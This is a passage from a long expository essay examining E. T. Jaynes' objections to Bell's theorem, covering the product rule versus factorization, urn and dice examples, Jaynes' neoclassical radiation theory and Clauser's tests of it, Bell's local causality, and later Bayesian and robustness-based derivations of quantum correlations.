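Getting from the second formula to the first takes two changes. One replaces P(λ|a,b) with P(λ), which is setting independence, and Jaynes granted it explicitly. The other change splits the joint probability into two factors. By the product rule,

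P(A,B|a,b,λ) = P(A|B,a,b,λ) P(B|a,b,λ)

Jaynes called this the "fundamentally correct" factorization. To turn it into Bell's, we have to delete B and b from the conditions on A, and a from the conditions on B. Cox's laws alone never permit this. The deletions need a further reason, and Jaynes thought Bell's reason was bad.

He supported this with the quantum predictions. For settings 45° apart, quantum theory gives a probability of 0.073 that both outcomes are +1, whereas independent outcomes would give 0.25. The product rule also gives 0.073, because the left outcome is +1 with probability 1/2 and, given that result, the right outcome is +1 with probability 0.146. Learning the left outcome therefore changes our prediction for the right, although learning only the left setting does not.

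Jaynes concluded that quantum theory agrees with the correct rules of probability where Bell's formula does not. But every consistent set of probabilities obeys the product rule, including those of the local models that Bell's theorem covers, so obeying it does not favour one theory over another. The comparison does show that Bell's factorization is an extra premise that needs defending.

### The urn

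Bell had exposed an unstated assumption in the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that hidden variables are impossible. Jaynes tried to do the same to Bell's argument and claimed to find at least two such assumptions. The first was that a conditional probability P(X|Y) expresses a physical influence of Y on X. As evidence, Jaynes cited Bell's own wording. Bell had said it would be strange if b were a causal factor for A, and had explained this as P(A|a,λ) depending on b, as though the two statements meant the same thing.

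Jaynes used draws from an urn to show that inference and influence can differ. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and a blindfolded person draws both, one after the other. The probability that the first ball is red is 1/2. If it is red, the probability that the second is red falls to 0. Here the first draw physically influences the second by removing the only red ball.

Now suppose we do not see the first ball and learn only that the second was red. The probability that the first was red also falls from 1/2 to 0, even though the second draw cannot have affected the first, which was already over. Someone who insisted that conditional probabilities always express influences would have to leave the probability at 1/2, which is wrong.

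The result holds for any mixture. With M red balls among N, the first ball is red with probability M/N. The second is red with probability

(M/N) × (M − 1)/(N − 1) + ((N − M)/N) × M/(N − 1) = M/N

where the two terms cover a red and a white first ball. Since the two draws have equal probabilities of being red, Bayes' theorem gives

P(first red | second red) = P(second red | first red) = (M − 1)/(N − 1)

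If two balls are drawn without replacement from five, three of them red, for instance, learning that either draw was red lowers the probability that the other was red from 0.6 to 0.5. The first draw influences the second by changing which balls remain, but the second can't influence the first, so learning its result only allows an inference about the first. Jaynes noted that the two conditional probabilities are equal whenever the order of the results doesn't affect their joint probability.

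The two-ball urn closely resembles the singlet state at equal settings. In both cases, knowing only that someone has made the other draw or measurement changes no probabilities, while knowing its result changes a probability from 1/2 to 0. Jaynes therefore held that what travels faster than light in the Bell experiment is "not a physical influence, but only a logical inference". In his view, the left-hand measurement changes what we know about the situation on the right, not the situation itself, so it doesn't matter which measurement comes first.

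This view also removes a difficulty that had troubled Einstein. An experimenter who measures the left particle's spin vertically assigns the right particle a state with a definite vertical spin, but would assign it a state with a definite horizontal spin after measuring horizontally. If a quantum state is a physical thing, a choice made on the left seems to determine what exists on the right. Jaynes replied that two different states might represent the same real situation, just as two different descriptions of what we know about a gas can fit the same arrangement of molecules.

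He returned to the first assumption two years later. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, considered a counter that registers random events at a fixed average rate r. If we know r, then the number of counts in the first minute tells us nothing about the second. Reasoning backwards is different. If we learn that n counts arrived in t minutes, the probability that k of them arrived in the first s minutes is

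P(k|n) = [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] (s/t)ᵏ (1 − s/t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The rate r does not appear in this formula. Suppose r is three counts a minute, but ten counts arrive in two minutes. Our best estimate for the first minute is then five counts, although r is the only physical cause in the problem.

Jaynes was right that conditional probabilities need not express influences, as his examples show, but applying those examples to Bell requires further argument. The ten counts include those from the first minute, so the total is partly an effect of the number we are estimating, whereas in a local theory the distant outcome is not an effect of the near one. The urn example is similarly doubtful as an analogy. We can learn about the first draw from the second only because we do not already know how the balls were arranged, and Bell's λ could include such facts. *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem* argues that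 Jaynes misunderstood Bell's reasoning on this point.

### Hidden variables that oscillate

Jaynes alleged a second assumption, about which theories Bell's integral covers. He thought the integral left out "just the class of theories that Einstein would have liked most". If λ is to replace the quantum state, it must change with time according to some law of motion, and Jaynes thought Bell's formula did not allow for this.

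He described how such a theory might work. Suppose quantum theory gives a spin measurement a constant probability of 0.7 of coming out +1. λ could be oscillating so that the result would be +1 for 70% of each cycle and −1 for the rest. The probability would then be a fraction of time, which is how Einstein had defined the probability of a state in his early papers. The result would depend on the exact moment of measurement and would look random to an experimenter who could not control the timing finely enough.

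For two particles with opposite spins, the hidden variables would presumably oscillate in step. The left-hand result and the exact time between the two measurements would then determine the right-hand result, whereas quantum theory gives only a probability. Jaynes valued this difference because an experiment might detect it. He thought the techniques physicists were developing for single-atom masers were approaching the necessary precision.

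Jaynes gave no equations for the oscillation and did not calculate a correlation from it, so this was a suggestion for a theory. Bell also may not have excluded such theories, since his 1964 proof lets λ be a set of functions, which could include functions of time.

### Gull's theorem

At the same meeting Jaynes heard the Cambridge physicist Steve Gull present a theorem titled "You can't program two independently running computers to emulate the EPR experiment". EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Each computer represents one station, and it must print an outcome after receiving its own setting but without learning the other's. A computer can contain a clock and run any oscillating process, so the theorem bears directly on Jaynes' second objection.

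Jaynes recognised this and added a discussion of it to his paper. He took Gull's argument to suggest that a local theory could match some quantum predictions only if present events depended on future ones, as in John Wheeler and Richard Feynman's theory of electromagnetism. Physicists would then get rid of "Bell's superluminal spook only to face Gull's teleological spook". He was not ready to accept this. He wrote that physicists had needed some 30 years to find von Neumann's hidden assumption and more than 20 to find Bell's, so it seemed reasonable to ask for one year to look for Gull's.

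In *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* (2015), Russell O'Connor, an admirer of Jaynes, attributes two claims to him. The first is that Bell's theorem does not by itself establish action at a distance, which O'Connor accepts because the many-worlds interpretation avoids it. The second is that a more informative theory might lie beneath quantum theory. O'Connor thinks Jaynes was entitled to hope for such a theory but wrong to suppose that it could be classical. This reading fits Jaynes' paper, where he claimed only that the usual conclusions were premature and conceded that experiments might have ruled out the theories that Bell's integral does cover.

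### What Jaynes wrote afterwards

Jaynes seems not to have published an answer to Gull. None of the later titles in the *Bibliography* on the website Larry Bretthorst maintains mentions Bell or Gull. The most likely place for an answer was *Probability in Quantum Theory* (Jaynes 1990, revised 1996). That paper repeats the complaint about the omelette and the reconciliation of Einstein with Bohr, but it mentions Gull only as a co-author of maximum-entropy software.

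In the 1990 paper, Jaynes acknowledged that we cannot keep the mathematics of quantum theory and just declare that its probabilities describe our ignorance. The reason is superposition, in which a quantum state combines two others with a definite phase between them. If an equal combination of "spin up" and "spin down" meant that the particle had one of these spins and we did not know which, a horizontal measurement would give +1 half the time. In fact the result is certain, and the phase determines whether it is +1 or −1. Jaynes' own example was an atom in a combination of energy states, where the phases determine the polarization of the light it emits.

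Jaynes inferred that the probabilities expressing our ignorance must refer to some deeper set of possibilities, which he left for future work to find. He added that Bell's arguments have "very little relevance" to that search. If the usual quantum probabilities are not the basic ones, a causal theory might even be better for failing to reproduce them as probabilities.

This does not avoid Bell's theorem. Experimenters calculate S from recorded outcomes, so a deeper theory has to produce those outcomes at the observed rates, whatever it treats as its basic probabilities. Jaynes accepted this in 1989, when he wrote that a local causal theory should predict the frequencies observed in real experiments.

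Jaynes repeats the urn argument in his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which Bretthorst edited from an incomplete manuscript and which appeared in 2003, five years after Jaynes' death. In a short section on quantum theory, Jaynes also argues that physicists find only probabilities because they have stopped looking for causes. He doesn't discuss Gull's theorem in either passage.

### The neoclassical theory of radiation

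Jaynes had a physical theory of his own, the neoclassical theory of radiation, which he developed long before he wrote about Bell. It describes how atoms and light behave, while the maximum-entropy rule assigns probabilities, so one can be right and the other wrong. Jaynes published on the theory between 1963 and 1980, mostly in papers on optics and atomic physics.

The theory treats light as a classical electromagnetic wave that obeys Maxwell's equations, so there are no photons. Atoms obey Schrödinger's equation, but the wave function describes a real distribution of electric charge. As this charge oscillates, it emits light, and the light acts back on the atom. The theory was attractive partly because quantum electrodynamics, the standard theory of light and matter, produces infinities that physicists must remove, while theories with classical light largely avoid them.

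In 1966 Jaynes defended the project by remarking that "physics goes forward on the shoulders of doubters, not believers". *Neoclassicism challenges QED* (*Physics Today*, 1972) reported that the physicist Peter Franken had responded with a $50 bet. Jaynes had ten years to use his theory to calculate either the Lamb shift (a small difference between two energy levels of hydrogen) or a correction to the electron's magnetism. Willis Lamb, who had discovered the shift, held the money. As of 1972, neither Jaynes nor Franken claimed to have won.

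The theory predicted that an atom exactly in the upper of two energy states would not radiate at all, because its charge oscillates only when the atom is in a mixture of the two. Jaynes compared such an atom to a pendulum balanced upside down, since the slightest disturbance would start the emission. Hyatt Gibbs tested this by exciting rubidium atoms with very short pulses of light. The atoms glowed most after pulses that should have left them fully excited, in excellent agreement with quantum electrodynamics. According to *Physics Today*, Jaynes objected that Gibbs had identified some of the pulses by assuming the standard theory. Gibbs answered that he had calibrated them using an effect that a theory with classical light can also explain.

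Lamb raised a similar problem from his 1947 experiments. He had separated excited hydrogen atoms from those in the lowest state, and the excited atoms still decayed normally. Jaynes' theory predicted that they would decay much more slowly without any admixture of the lowest state. Jaynes replied that the separation was itself an inference from conventional theory.

A test with pairs of photons was harder to dispute. Clauser (1971), in *Experimental Limitations to the Validity of Semiclassical Radiation Theories*, analysed an experiment by Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins, who had excited calcium atoms that then emitted two flashes of light in quick succession. A polarizer and a detector stood on each side. Suppose, as is most favourable to a classical theory, that both flashes have the same polarization angle θ, which varies at random from atom to atom. A perfect polarizer at angle φ transmits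 a fraction cos²(φ − θ) of the light, and the chance of a detection is proportional to that fraction. Averaging the product over θ gives

coincidence rate ∝ 1/4 + (1/8) cos 2(φ₁ − φ₂)

The rate is 3/8 when the polarizers are parallel and 1/8 when they are crossed, so the smallest rate is never less than a third of the largest. Quantum theory gives a rate proportional to cos²(φ₁ − φ₂), which falls to zero. For the imperfect polarizers in the experiment, the predictions and the result were:

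| | Smallest coincidence rate divided by largest |
|---|---|
| Theories with classical light | at least 0.55 |
| Quantum theory | 0.15 |
| Measured by Kocher and Commins | 0.14 ± 0.02 |

Clauser also solved Jaynes' own equations for an atom emitting two flashes and found the same lower limit. The argument relies only on the rule for polarizers and on detection being proportional to intensity. Physicists had tested both well for ordinary light.

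Clauser's calculation has the same form as Bell's integral, with the polarization of the flashes as λ. Each detector responds only to its own polarizer and the light that reaches it. If the polarizers recorded both possible outcomes, the correlation would be half as strong as in quantum theory, and S would reach only √2, or about 1.41. Jaynes later complained that Bell's class excluded the most worthwhile local theories, but the local theory he had worked out in detail belonged to that class.

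In 1974 Clauser published a further experiment, which did not depend on polarization. He placed a half-silvered mirror on each side of a source of photon pairs, with two detectors behind each mirror. Let I₁ and I₂ be the intensities of the classical pulses on the two sides. Coincidences between detectors on the same side measure the average of I₁² or of I₂², and coincidences between opposite sides measure the average of I₁I₂. For any classical pulses,

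⟨I₁I₂⟩² ≤ ⟨I₁²⟩⟨I₂²⟩

where the brackets denote averages. Photons can break this limit, because a single photon sets off only one of the two detectors behind its mirror, while its partner can set off a detector on the opposite side. Laussy, in *Clauser74b*, notes that same-side coincidences from the mercury atoms were no rarer than chance, since too many atoms were emitting at once for the effect of single photons to show there directly. The combined rates still violated the inequality. This ruled out any theory in which light is a classical wave and the chance of detection is proportional to its intensity.

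Jaynes did not abandon classical explanations of radiation. Much of *Probability in Quantum Theory* argues that an atom's own field can account for effects that physicists attributed to fluctuations in empty space. He calculated that a classical oscillator surrounded by a field initially at rest loses energy and shifts in frequency. With values typical of an atom, the shift is about the size of the Lamb shift. His model was not a hydrogen atom, so this was not the calculation Franken had asked for. It showed that a frequency shift does not require fluctuations in empty space, but it did not explain Clauser's coincidences.

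## The reply that Bell's factorization is a physical hypothesis

Jaynes accused Bell of mistaking inference for causal influence, but Bell clearly distinguished the two in his papers from 1976 onwards. He treated factorization as a hypothesis about nature, which the rules of probability neither require nor forbid. On this hypothesis, anything we can learn about the result at one station from the result at the other comes from causes they share, so someone who knew all of those causes would learn nothing more from the distant result.

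### Local causality

Bell set out the hypothesis in the 1976 paper that opens *An Exchange on Local Beables* by Bell, Clauser and colleagues. "Beables" was his word for whatever a theory treats as really there, such as fields, switch settings and instrument readings. He considered two events so far apart that light from one cannot reach the other in time. Neither should cause the other, but they may still be correlated, because both can have causes in the past from which light could have reached both. Bell wrote that information from the distant region can usefully supplement an incomplete record of that shared past, but should be redundant once the record is complete. He called this local causality, and philosophers say that the shared past "screens off" each event from the other.

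Bell restated the condition in his 1990 paper "La nouvelle cuisine", which Hofer-Szabó (2017) quotes in *Bell's local causality in local physical theories*. In this version, a distant event must not change the local probabilities when the local event's past is "already sufficiently specified". Both versions allow us to learn about one event from a distant one whenever we know less than that.

In 1976 Bell derived factorization in two steps. He began with "a standard rule of probability", the product rule in the form that Jaynes called fundamentally correct thirteen years later. He then applied local causality, which removes B and b from the conditions on A, and a from the conditions on B. In the exchange that followed, Shimony, Horne and Clauser criticised Bell's treatment of the settings but accepted these deletions as "certainly legitimate" consequences of local causality.

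Potvin (2004) illustrates the relation between the product rule and factorization with dice in *Influence and Inference in Bell’s Theorem*. Someone shakes a red, a green and a blue die in a cup and throws them. By the product rule, the probability of the three results is

P(r,g,b) = P(r|g,b) P(g|b) P(b)

If we know that the dice were shaken for a long time and rolled a long way, we can shorten this to P(r) P(g) P(b). The shorter formula is a special case that contains physical information the longer one lacks. It might be wrong, for example if someone has hidden magnets in the dice, and repeated throws would reveal the error.

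Even Graft (2014), who defends local realism in *On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism*, rejects the charge that Bell misused probability. He describes the inequality as arithmetic combined with a hypothesis, so a violation counts against the hypothesis. But Graft writes the hypothesis without λ, as P(A|B,a,b) = P(A|a). This would rule out all correlation between the stations, and Jaynes' complaint about it would be fair. The complaint does not apply to Bell's version because λ appears in every term.

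### Heart attacks and socks

In *Bertlmann's Socks and the Nature of Reality*, Bell (1981) explained screening off with the example of heart attacks in Lille and Lyons. The daily numbers rise and fall together, though nobody thinks that a heart attack in one city causes one in the other. Hot weather affects both cities, and so, Bell suggested, do family quarrels and overeating on Sundays. He argued that if we could identify enough of these factors and hold them fixed, the remaining fluctuations in the two cities would be independent.

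Suppose, for example, that half of all days are hot, and that each city has a bad day for heart attacks with probability 0.8 in hot weather and 0.2 in cool weather. Someone who knows nothing about the weather gives a bad day in Lille a probability of 0.5. News of a bad day in Lyons raises this to 0.68, because it suggests that the day was probably hot. But someone who already knows that the day was hot gives a bad day in Lille a probability of 0.8, and has no reason to change this on hearing the news from Lyons.

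The socks belonged to Bell's colleague Reinhold Bertlmann, who always wore two of different colours. Anyone who saw that one was pink knew at once that the other was not, and Bell saw no mystery in this. Bell also criticised the physicist Max Born for thinking Einstein's principle was that an observation in one place can teach us nothing about another. Bell replied that Einstein accepted distant correlations and objected only to the idea that an intervention in one place could immediately influence another.

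This is the same distinction Jaynes drew, so Bell did not overlook it. Jaynes quoted against him a passage about b being a causal factor for A, but that passage concerns a probability in which λ is already given. Since λ includes the common causes, they cannot explain any remaining dependence on b. Bell did assume that a correlation needs some explanation, and a physicist could refuse to look for one. Jaynes could hardly do so, since he complained that physicists had stopped looking for causes.

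### The urn with its contents known

Jaynes' urn satisfies Bell's condition. For the urn with one red and one white ball, λ can be the order in which the blindfolded person will draw them. If we don't know λ, learning that the second ball was red lowers the probability that the first was red from 1/2 to 0. If we know that the white ball comes first, that probability is already 0, and learning the second result doesn't change it. Likewise, for the urn with three red balls among five, learning that one ball was red lowers the probability that the other was red from 0.6 to 0.5 only if we don't know the order.

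Factorization holds here even though the first draw physically affects the second, because the order fixes both results. An urn is therefore a poor test of whether factorization can detect influences. It also has no settings, since nobody chooses between different questions to ask about a ball. If we score red as +1 and white as −1, there is only one correlation, E, to put in all four places of the CHSH expression:

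S = E − E + E + E = 2E

Since E lies between −1 and 1, S must lie between −2 and 2 for any urn. The two-ball urn reaches the lower limit, with E = −1 and S = −2. Jaynes' example reproduces the perfect opposition at equal settings, which a local theory can easily explain, but it leaves out the choice of settings on which the theorem depends.

### From perfect opposition to definite outcomes

When the two settings are equal, the outcomes are always opposite. Factorization allows this only if λ fixes both outcomes, so local causality leads to the determinism that Jaynes favoured. Drezet (2023) gives the proof in *Local causality in the works of Einstein, Bohm and Bell*. The proof applies to every direction the experimenters might have chosen, as long as λ does not depend on their choice.

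A model by Potvin shows the problem that arises if outcomes remain partly random. Each particle has a definite spin direction, opposite to its partner's, and yields +1 with probability cos²(x/2), where x is the angle between that direction and the setting. This matches quantum theory for a single particle, but the correlation for pairs is only −½ cos θ. When the settings are equal, the outcomes agree a quarter of the time, whereas quantum theory predicts that they never agree.

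To show why definite outcomes cause trouble at other angles, Bell imagined a consumer organisation that washes socks at 0°, 45° and 90°. Suppose a new sock would survive 0° but not 90°. If it would also survive 45°, it belongs to the group that would survive 45° but not 90°. If it would not, it belongs to the group that would survive 0° but not 45°. So the number of socks that would survive 0° but not 90° cannot exceed the sum of the sizes of those two groups. Nobody can wash a new sock twice, but if the two socks in a pair always behave alike, the testers can wash each one at a different temperature.

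For particles, the temperatures become measurement angles, and surviving becomes an outcome of +1. Since partners give opposite outcomes, a particle that would give +1 at 0° but −1 at 45° has a partner that would give +1 at 45°. The inequality then concerns the probability that both stations record +1:

P(0°, 45°) + P(45°, 90°) ≥ P(0°, 90°)

Quantum theory gives 0.073 for each term on the left and 0.25 for the term on the right. The left side totals 0.146, which is less than 0.25, so no assignment of definite outcomes can reproduce these probabilities. No real apparatus achieves perfect opposition, so Bell then gave the CHSH version, which does not need it.

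### Distant settings and distant outcomes

The philosopher Jon Jarrett showed in 1984 that factorization combines two requirements. Independence from the distant setting means that

P(A|a,b,λ) = P(A|a,λ)

Independence from the distant outcome means that

P(A|B,a,b,λ) = P(A|a,b,λ)

and the same must hold with the stations exchanged. Substituting these equations into the product rule gives factorization. Conversely, summing the factorized formula over B gives independence from the distant setting, and dividing it by P(B|b,λ) then gives independence from the distant outcome.

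| Theory | What λ contains | Can the distant setting change the probability? | Can the distant outcome change the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory with nothing added | The quantum state | No | Yes |
| De Broglie–Bohm theory | The quantum state and the particles' positions | Yes | No |
| Bell's 1964 local model | A shared direction | No | No |

Quantum theory violates only independence from the distant outcome, as the probabilities at 45° showed. Bell's 1976 paper gives a simpler example, a radioactive nucleus that emits one alpha particle towards a distant ring of counters. Each counter has some chance of registering the particle, but the chance falls to zero if another counter has registered it. The counters' results therefore remain correlated even given the quantum state. A local theory can explain this correlation by adding a definite direction for the particle from the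 start. Bell's theorem shows that no such local addition can explain the correlations of the singlet state.

Dependence on a distant outcome looks much like Jaynes' logical inference. Physicists who reject hidden variables can read it that way, but Jaynes wanted hidden causes that fix the results. If λ and the settings fix both outcomes, learning B adds no information about A, so independence from the distant outcome holds automatically. A theory of this kind that exceeds the CHSH limit must then make A depend on the distant setting. Jaynes' urn does not explain that dependence, which cannot be an inference about hidden facts because λ is already taken as known and, as Jaynes granted, a freely chosen setting carries no information about λ.

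### Bell's theorem as Bayesian inference

In 1990 the physicist Anthony Garrett, who shared Jaynes' Bayesian approach, derived the theorem entirely as a problem of inference. Suppose we measure the left particle. The outcome tells us something about that particle's internal variable. Because the source prepared the particles together, it also tells us something about the internal variable of the right particle, which the measurement has left unchanged if locality holds. We can then predict the right outcome. In symbols,

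P(B|A,a,b) = ∫ P(B|b,λ) P(λ|A,a) dλ

where Bayes' theorem gives P(λ|A,a) = P(A|a,λ) P(λ)/P(A|a). Multiplying both sides by P(A|a) produces Bell's integral. Every conditional probability in this derivation expresses an inference, and no influence passes between the stations, yet the limit of 2 still follows.

We can follow the inference in Bell's own local model, where λ is a shared direction. If the left outcome is +1, λ must lie within 90° of the left setting. If the right setting is 45° away, a quarter of those directions give +1 on the right, so the probability of +1 on the right given +1 on the left is 0.25. Quantum theory gives 0.146, so we can infer more about the right outcome from the left one than we can in this model. Another local model could match quantum theory at this angle, but none can match it for all four pairs of settings in the CHSH expression.

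Garrett concluded that locality fails, since it was effectively the only physical assumption in the derivation. He still insisted that hidden variables must underlie the statistics, because he thought rejecting them meant giving up on explanation. One can therefore accept both Jaynes' view of probability and his demand for causes, and still conclude that those causes are nonlocal.

The derivation can be made more general with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables the probability of each variable depends on directly. In Bell's network, arrows run from a and λ to A, and from b and λ to B. The diagram stands for the formula

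P(a,b,λ,A,B) = P(a) P(b) P(λ) P(A|a,λ) P(B|b,λ)

Any set of probabilities with this structure obeys the CHSH limit, whatever the variables represent. The arrows need not stand for causes, so the limit cannot depend on confusing inference with influence. The claim that this diagram is right for two distant stations is a physical hypothesis, and a violation of the limit shows that it is false. To account for the violation, we might add an arrow from one station to the other or from λ to the settings, or we might deny that λ can be an ordinary variable.

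Potvin applied a similar test to the kind of theory Jaynes wanted. He supposed that hidden causes C₀ at the source, and Cₐ and C_b in the two instruments, fix every result. The theory can reproduce any quantum prediction if the probabilities of these causes may depend on the settings, but the causes must be independent of the settings if the experimenters choose freely. Potvin argued, without a formal proof, that the theory then faces the same difficulty as his model with spin directions. This can be proved by letting λ stand for all three causes together. Each outcome then depends only on λ and its own setting, so the limit is 2.

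### What remains of Jaynes' objection

Jaynes was right that the theorem does not by itself prove action at a distance. Bell wrote in 1981 that "mere correlation between distant events" does not imply it, and he ended the socks paper with four possible responses to the theorem. Quantum theory might fail in more demanding experiments. The settings might not be independent of the hidden variables. Influences might travel faster than light. Or Bohr might have been right that there is no reality below the scale of everyday objects.

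Bell's readers disagree about how much these alternatives weaken the conclusion. Norsen (2007), in *J.S. Bell's Concept of Local Causality*, holds that Bell saw a conflict between quantum theory and the causal structure of relativity, not a refutation of hidden variables. Drezet agrees that the conflict affects quantum theory itself, with or without hidden variables. Brown and Timpson (2014), in *Bell on Bell's theorem*, point out that Bell's idea of nonlocality changed greatly between 1964 and 1990, and regard the many-worlds interpretation as free of action at a distance. All of them can accept the mathematics, but they differ over whether violating local causality amounts to an influence between the stations.

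The formula Bell used also does not follow from local causality alone. Bell warned in 1990 that the step from the intuitive idea to the mathematics should be viewed "with the utmost suspicion". Ciepielewski and Okon (2022), in *From locality to factorizability*, show that the step needs a further assumption, roughly that the detailed states of the two measuring instruments are independent of each other. They note that this assumption is similar to setting independence but separate from it. Luc (2025), in *What are the bearers of hidden states?*, argues that whether the derivation succeeds depends on where in space and time the hidden states are located. These criticisms are more precise than Jaynes' because they identify which physical premise is missing. A theory that rejected the independence of the instruments would still have to explain why their internal states are correlated in just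 the way needed to reproduce quantum predictions.

### Horvat's alternative to local causality

In the best current version of Jaynes' doubt, factorization is a physical hypothesis, but relativity does not support it. Horvat (2026), in *Locality, Probability and the Relevance of History*, starts from theories without chance. In such a theory, relativity requires that what happens at a place depends only on events in the immediate past from which light could have reached it. If those events are the same in two possible worlds, what happens next there must also be the same.

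Bell extended this to theories with chance by requiring the events in the immediate past to fix the probability of what happens next. Horvat thinks this mixes two kinds of thing, because it has events determine probabilities. He proposes that probabilities should determine probabilities instead. If two starting conditions for the world give the same probabilities for all events in the immediate past of some place, they must also give the same probabilities for what happens at that place. Horvat calls this rule Probabilistic Locality. It reduces to the rule for theories without chance when every probability is 0 or 1.

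Neither criterion alone implies the other, but Horvat proves that his implies Bell's if history is irrelevant, meaning that the complete present state of the world fixes the probabilities for the future, whatever came before it. To see why, suppose that a theory violates Bell's criterion, so that the probability of A depends on a distant event even when A's immediate past is fixed. We can describe two complete present states that are the same in A's past but differ far away and give A different probabilities. If history is irrelevant, we can start the world afresh in either state without changing those probabilities. The two starting conditions are then the same in A's past but give A different probabilities, which violates Probabilistic Locality.

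If history matters, we cannot start the world afresh in this way. Horvat illustrates this with imaginary organisms that change shape and colour. A red pyramid becomes a red cube or a red sphere with equal probability, and a red cube that came from a pyramid always turns blue. If history is irrelevant, every red cube must turn blue. But perhaps red cubes that came from red spheres stay red, and half of all red cubes turn blue when we average over their origins. Horvat suggests that the dependence between distant outcomes might likewise exist only for pairs with a particular history, such as coming from a singlet source, and vanish when we average over every history that could have led to the same present.

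The argument shows that Bell's criterion is not the only way to extend relativity's lesson to theories with chance, but it doesn't explain the correlations. Bell's λ can include history, and in his 1976 version it covers the whole shared past. We can therefore put the singlet source and everything that preceded it into λ. Even then, any theory that exceeds the CHSH limit with freely chosen settings must violate factorization. In Horvat's picture, learning the distant outcome still changes the local probability when we hold the actual history fixed, and the change disappears only when we average over other histories. Bell asked for an explanation of the correlation in the pairs that experimenters actually prepare, and averaging over pairs with other histories does not provide one.

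Probabilistic Locality is also a weak requirement. Horvat acknowledges that a theory that allows only one starting condition satisfies it trivially, whatever its correlations, because there is no second one to compare it with. He has not yet constructed a theory that satisfies the requirement and reproduces a Bell experiment, nor has he examined the related three-particle experiments. The de Broglie–Bohm theory appears to fail the requirement even for a single particle at a beam splitter, because where the particle emerges depends on a phase in its quantum state that the probabilities of its earlier positions do not reflect.

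Horvat hopes his criterion allows "something like a 'local-realist' theory of the quantum", but such a theory would not be the kind Jaynes wanted. If hidden causes fix every outcome, Probabilistic Locality becomes the ordinary rule that each outcome depends only on its own past, and Bell's limit still follows when the settings are free. The proposal can therefore help only a theory in which some events happen by chance even given everything that came before them. Jaynes regarded belief in that kind of chance as the mind projection fallacy.

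## Attempts to derive quantum correlations from inference or context

Jaynes never derived the singlet correlation from his own principles. Some physicists who share his view of probability have tried to derive it by asking what correlation a careful reasoner should expect from a reproducible experiment. Others argue that Bell combined the results of experiments that have no common probability distribution. To support local realism, either approach would have to show that a local rule could produce each outcome from its own setting.

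### The most robust correlation

The fullest derivation comes from De Raedt, Katsnelson and Michielsen (2013), in *Quantum theory as the most robust description of reproducible experiments*. They start from the rules that Cox derived and Jaynes adopted, and add assumptions about the experiment without using quantum theory. Each repetition is independent of the others. At each station, +1 and −1 are equally likely. Turning both instruments together changes nothing, so only the angle θ between the settings matters. The probability of a pair of outcomes must then have the form

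P(A,B|θ) = [1 + AB E(θ)]/4

and only the correlation E(θ) remains unknown.

To find it, De Raedt and colleagues require the results to be robust. If a tiny change in the angle altered the statistics drastically, nobody could reproduce the experiment. Suppose an experimenter records N pairs at angle θ, and we ask how much worse a slightly different angle, θ + ε, would explain the data. When the frequencies match the probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is about −(Nε²/2)I, where

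I = Σ (1/P)(dP/dθ)²

and the sum covers the four pairs of outcomes. Statisticians call I the Fisher information. It measures how sharply data distinguish neighbouring values of a parameter, so a small I means that the results are insensitive to the angle. Substituting the formula for P gives

I = (E′²/2)[1/(1 + E) + 1/(1 − E)] = E′²/(1 − E²)

where E′ is the rate at which E changes with θ.

De Raedt and colleagues then require I to be the same at every angle. If its constant value is K², the equation integrates to

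E(θ) = cos(Kθ + φ)

A full turn restores the original arrangement, so K must be a whole number. The derivation excludes K = 0, because the angle would then make no difference and we would learn nothing from the experiment. The smallest remaining value is K = 1. Since θ and −θ describe the same arrangement, φ must be 0° or 180°, which for K = 1 leaves cos θ or −cos θ. The two differ only in which outcome we label +1 at one of the stations, and −cos θ is the singlet correlation.

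Robustness is a real feature of this correlation. If two settings meant to be equal are 1° apart, quantum theory predicts equal outcomes for about 0.008% of pairs, while Bell's local model, with its straight-line correlation, predicts 0.56%. The local model's Fisher information is 0.41 at 90° and grows without limit as the settings approach each other.

But insensitivity alone does not select the singlet correlation. For −cos θ, I equals 1 at every angle. For −½ cos θ, the correlation in Potvin's local model with partly random outcomes,

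I = sin²θ/(4 − cos²θ)

which never exceeds 1/4. The weaker correlation is therefore less sensitive than the quantum one at every angle, and only the demand for uniform sensitivity excludes it. De Raedt and colleagues justify this demand by saying that the solution must be robust for all angles, but −½ cos θ is already more robust at all of them. The uniformity requirement is a substantial assumption, and it does most of the work.

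The derivation also leaves out any mechanism. It gives the probability of a pair of outcomes from the angle between the settings, which depends on both stations, but it does not explain how the left instrument produces A from only its own setting and whatever arrives from the source. De Raedt and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation adds nothing to the debate about locality and realism. They allow for an underlying causal mechanism, though Bell's theorem still restricts what it could be.

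They apply the same method to other quantum equations. To obtain the Schrödinger equation, they require the laws of classical mechanics to hold on average, then choose one constant to match Planck's. In a later review, *Quantum theory as plausible reasoning applied to data obtained by robust experiments*, De Raedt, Katsnelson and Michielsen (2016) describe quantum theory as common sense applied to reproducible data. Their aim resembles Jaynes', but they depart from him by excluding personal degrees of belief and setting their probabilities equal to observed frequencies.

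### Simulations that pair detections by arrival time

De Raedt has also looked for a mechanism. *Event-based computer simulation model of Aspect-type experiments strictly satisfying Einstein's locality conditions* (De Raedt, De Raedt and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that generates detections one pair at a time from local information. *Simulating Quantum Physics Experiments One Event at a Time* (De Raedt, 2026) presents a recent version as a game in which pairs of walkers carry dials and never communicate.

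The program imitates experiments with polarized light, for which the quantum correlation is −cos 2θ. The source gives the left photon a random polarization angle φ and the right photon the angle φ + 90°. With its polarizer at angle a, the left station records +1 if cos 2(φ − a) is positive and −1 if it is negative. This is a flat version of Bell's local model. The station also delays the photon by a random time between zero and

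T = T₀ sin² 2(φ − a)

The right station does the same with its own photon and setting. An analyst then compares the two lists and keeps a pair only if the arrival times differ by no more than a window W.

If the analyst keeps every pair, the correlation is a straight line, as in Bell's model. If W is very small, it becomes exactly −cos 2θ. The reason is that the chance of two random delays nearly coinciding is about 2W divided by the larger of the two maximum delays. The analyst therefore tends to lose pairs for which either maximum is long. When we average over φ with this weighting, pairs with opposite outcomes contribute in proportion to cot θ, and pairs with equal outcomes in proportion to tan θ. For angles between 0° and 90°, the correlation is

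E = (tan θ − cot θ)/(tan θ + cot θ) = −cos 2θ

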